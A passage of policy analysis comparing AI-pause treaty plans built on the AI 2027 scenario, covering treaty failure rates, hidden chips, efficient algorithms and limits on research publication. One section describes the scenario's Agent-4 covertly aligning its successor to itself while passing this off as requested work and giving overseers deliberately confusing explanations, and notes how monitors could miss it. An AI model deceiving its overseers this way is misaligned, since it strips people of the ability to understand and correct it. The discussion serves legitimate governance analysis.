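At these rates, a deal would have an even chance of lasting seven or eight years. A three-month hold like OpenBrain's would have only about a 2% risk of failing, although OpenBrain has no treaty and its time runs out when DeepCent catches up. For an even chance of lasting 30 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 2.3%, roughly a quarter of what Lifland's figures imply. Supporters of a decades-long halt need either a much sturdier treaty than he expects or a way to renew it after it fails.

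The team's other estimate gives the deal roughly a 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by 2040, about ten years in. If the risk stayed constant, the chance would be 58–64%, but Lifland does not assume a constant risk. Together, the two estimates imply that a deal that survived its first five years would have about a 17–23% chance of failing in the next five, or 4–5% a year, around half the earlier rate. Both estimates are too rough to rely on heavily, but a falling risk fits Lifland's view that better AI may help to stabilise the deal.

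Under Plan A, the hold at top-expert level begins about five years after the deal. Lifland estimates a 60–65% chance that the deal is still working by then. On that estimate, the deal would fail before the planned hold in more than a third of cases, and the outcome would depend on how capable companies' AI had become by the time it failed.

The case for a hold is strongest if alignment takes between one and ten years, roughly the range Kokotajlo finds plausible with enough trustworthy AI researchers. If a company could solve alignment in a few months at racing speed, nobody would need a treaty, and if it takes 30 years, the treaty will probably fail first.

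### A deal that fails after three years

In the constant-risk table, the chance of failure within three years is about one in four, so Lifland's main comparison of Plan A with Plan S concerns a fairly likely case. He prefers Plan A in that case because improving AIs would have done more useful work by then on alignment and better collective decisions, provided that companies can raise capabilities with high confidence in safety.

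However, the two plans differ for less than three years, because Plan A also begins with a pause of about a year. By the end of the third year, Plan A has had about two years of rising capability, and companies are a little under halfway to top-expert level.

They would also restart the race from there. Without a deal, the whole climb would take about a year. After three years of Plan S, companies would still have about that year ahead, while after three years of Plan A they would have perhaps six or seven months. The chips they had built in the meantime could shorten that further. Lifland's argument therefore holds only if two years of research with improving AIs is worth more than being five or six months further from top-expert AI. That seems plausible if the AIs are good at alignment research, but much less clear if they are mostly good at coding, as one critic of the plan expects.

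Neither plan would preserve an American lead, because rivals could still catch up to the companies that stopped at the ceiling. One commenter points out that if every company paused at the level of Claude Mythos, China would presumably still build its own equivalent. With published research, nobody could easily pull ahead again. If the deal then collapsed, dozens of companies might be able to build superintelligence, compared with perhaps one or two before it.

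Lifland also guesses a deal is more likely to fail under Plan S, because better AIs would help people invent technology that makes cheating harder, such as reliable lie detectors and ways to check what a data centre is doing without exposing its secrets. He is not confident about this, since AI progress could upset the deal in other ways. He thinks racing ahead during the deal would probably make the deal less stable than Plan A's slower progress would, even before AI reached top-expert level.

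The critic who sees today's level as a natural boundary replies that moving closer to dangerous capabilities does nothing to keep a deal together. Once the parties have crossed that boundary, they have no equally obvious place to stop. Under Plan A they would have to agree each time they raised the ceiling. If they did so twice a year for four years, and each round had a 3% chance of breaking the deal (a made-up figure for illustration), these negotiations alone would have about a 22% chance of breaking it. A plan that forbids new training has no such rounds until training resumes.

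Both arguments could be right about different years. A clear boundary probably matters most when governments are signing and have few ways to check on each other, while better inspection technology would matter later. But the deal has to survive the early years to benefit from that technology.

The stakes of each negotiation also grow under Plan A. The critic who faults the AI Futures Project's proposal for lacking decision procedures adds that governments may refuse to sign, since a failure to agree could destroy an ever-larger share of both economies. If governments did sign, the growing stakes might make leaders more careful, or let the more reckless side extract concessions. Lifland's figures don't show which effect would be stronger.

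### Millions of experts under a ceiling

A hold at top-expert level faces an objection that an earlier halt does not. *AI 2027* gives some support to the commenter who expects millions of expert AIs to produce superintelligence within a few years, whatever the rules. In that scenario, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence about three months after Agent-4 arrives, using 300,000 copies of it, far fewer than Plan A would have. But those copies are allowed to build their successors, which the legal AIs under Plan A would not be.

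Monitoring may not catch every violation, because a monitor could read everything in a project and still miss its purpose. Agent-4 openly does most of its work on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4, since that research looks very similar to what OpenBrain has asked for. When people ask it to explain its results, it claims that they are too complicated and gives needlessly confusing answers.

Another participant in the discussion answers that under Plan A, an AI would have to explain its whole technique before anyone used it to build a successor. Regulators should reject a false explanation, and people could use a true one to align the successor to themselves. This is a good answer as long as regulators reject designs that nobody understands. OpenBrain's leaders accept Agent-5 because China is close behind. Regulators under a treaty would have less reason to hurry, but they would have to keep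 rejecting such designs for five years while companies and their customers asked for better models.

The same participant suggests another reading of the objection. If so many expert AIs could reach superintelligence within a few years, they might solve alignment just as quickly, and the hold could end early. Agent-4 solves a version of the problem in about two months by working out how to align Agent-5 to itself. This is weak evidence about what AIs could do for people, though, because Agent-4's problem is easier: it can build copies of itself into its successor, which people cannot do with themselves.

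### Hidden chips

Even if nobody builds superintelligence openly, somebody might build it in secret. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners claim, and also find any undeclared chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the plan expresses confidence about the known sites. About 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that owners could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

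The scenario's world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, so the 1.5% that inspectors are assumed to miss would be about 3 million. In the branch where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000, a sixth of that, and the team expects the project to need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

That estimate depends heavily on the project's size. If one government had gathered all 3 million missing chips, its project would have a fifth, rather than a thirtieth, of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. It would presumably need less time, but it would be easier to detect. The estimate also depends on how many new algorithms reach the project.

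A decade is only slightly longer than Plan A's schedule, so a much longer hold would outlast the margin. The team expects inspection to improve in the meantime. By 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and better monitoring of data centres have made officials very confident that no secret project exists. The team thinks the deal is about five times as likely to fail by 2040 as a covert project is to reach top-expert level, so by its estimates politics threatens the hold more than hidden chips do.

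### A much more efficient algorithm

Counting chips works only if dangerous AI needs a lot of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cites AI's need for computing power as a main reason to base inspections on computing power, and predicts that this need will grow as systems gain wider abilities. The sceptic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement who expects researchers to find a far more efficient learning algorithm rejects this premise.

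Figures in *AI 2027* show how much room there might be to make AI training more efficient. Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn the same skills. By the scenario's rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, which equals the training limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues.

Agent-4's training takes about 4 × 10²⁸ operations, enough to give it the knowledge of ten human lifetimes. A hidden project with 500,000 chips, running at the 40% of full speed that the scenario assumes, would need about six years to repeat that training. With an algorithm as efficient as the brain, it would need about 14 hours by the same arithmetic. Real training would take longer because some learning has to happen in sequence, but the number of hidden chips would hardly matter any more. Even the 16 chips that the draft treaty lets people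 keep unmonitored could do one lifetime's worth of computation in about five years.

Nobody knows whether such an algorithm is within reach. Another commenter estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that the new methods work only with a great deal of computing power, so a small laboratory could not use most of them to overtake large ones. But if the number of operations needed kept falling threefold a year, researchers would close a 4,000-fold gap in about seven and a half years, or about 15 if the treaty halved the rate of improvement, measured in doublings. The gap could take longer to close, or never close, because the trend may stop well short of the brain's efficiency and Plan A's companies might start from worse algorithms than Agent-4's.

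The sceptic would restrict the spread of ideas as well as chips. Since the Second World War, the American government has restricted what experts may publish about sensitive uses of radar, and its rules on nuclear weapons are stricter. Under similar rules for AI, only researchers with security clearances could see advanced methods, and passing them on would be a serious crime. The United States and China would each place officials in the other's laboratories. The sceptic notes that most advances in AI came from openly shared ideas, such as the transformer, which Google published, so banning publication should slow the field.

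This is nearly the opposite of Plan A's research transparency. One of the plan's writers replies that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims, though he is open to them if the political will exists and people can reduce the harm. The sceptic cares less about such judgements because he wants to ban new models altogether.

Another participant asks what would hold a treaty together once American and Chinese officials, working in each other's laboratories, had both learned an extremely efficient algorithm. Either government could then run a superintelligence without the other knowing, and each would have to trust that the other was too afraid of misaligned AI to try. The sceptic admits this would still be very bad and puts the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if only the two governments had the algorithm. He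 wants the restrictions mainly because they might delay the algorithm's discovery.
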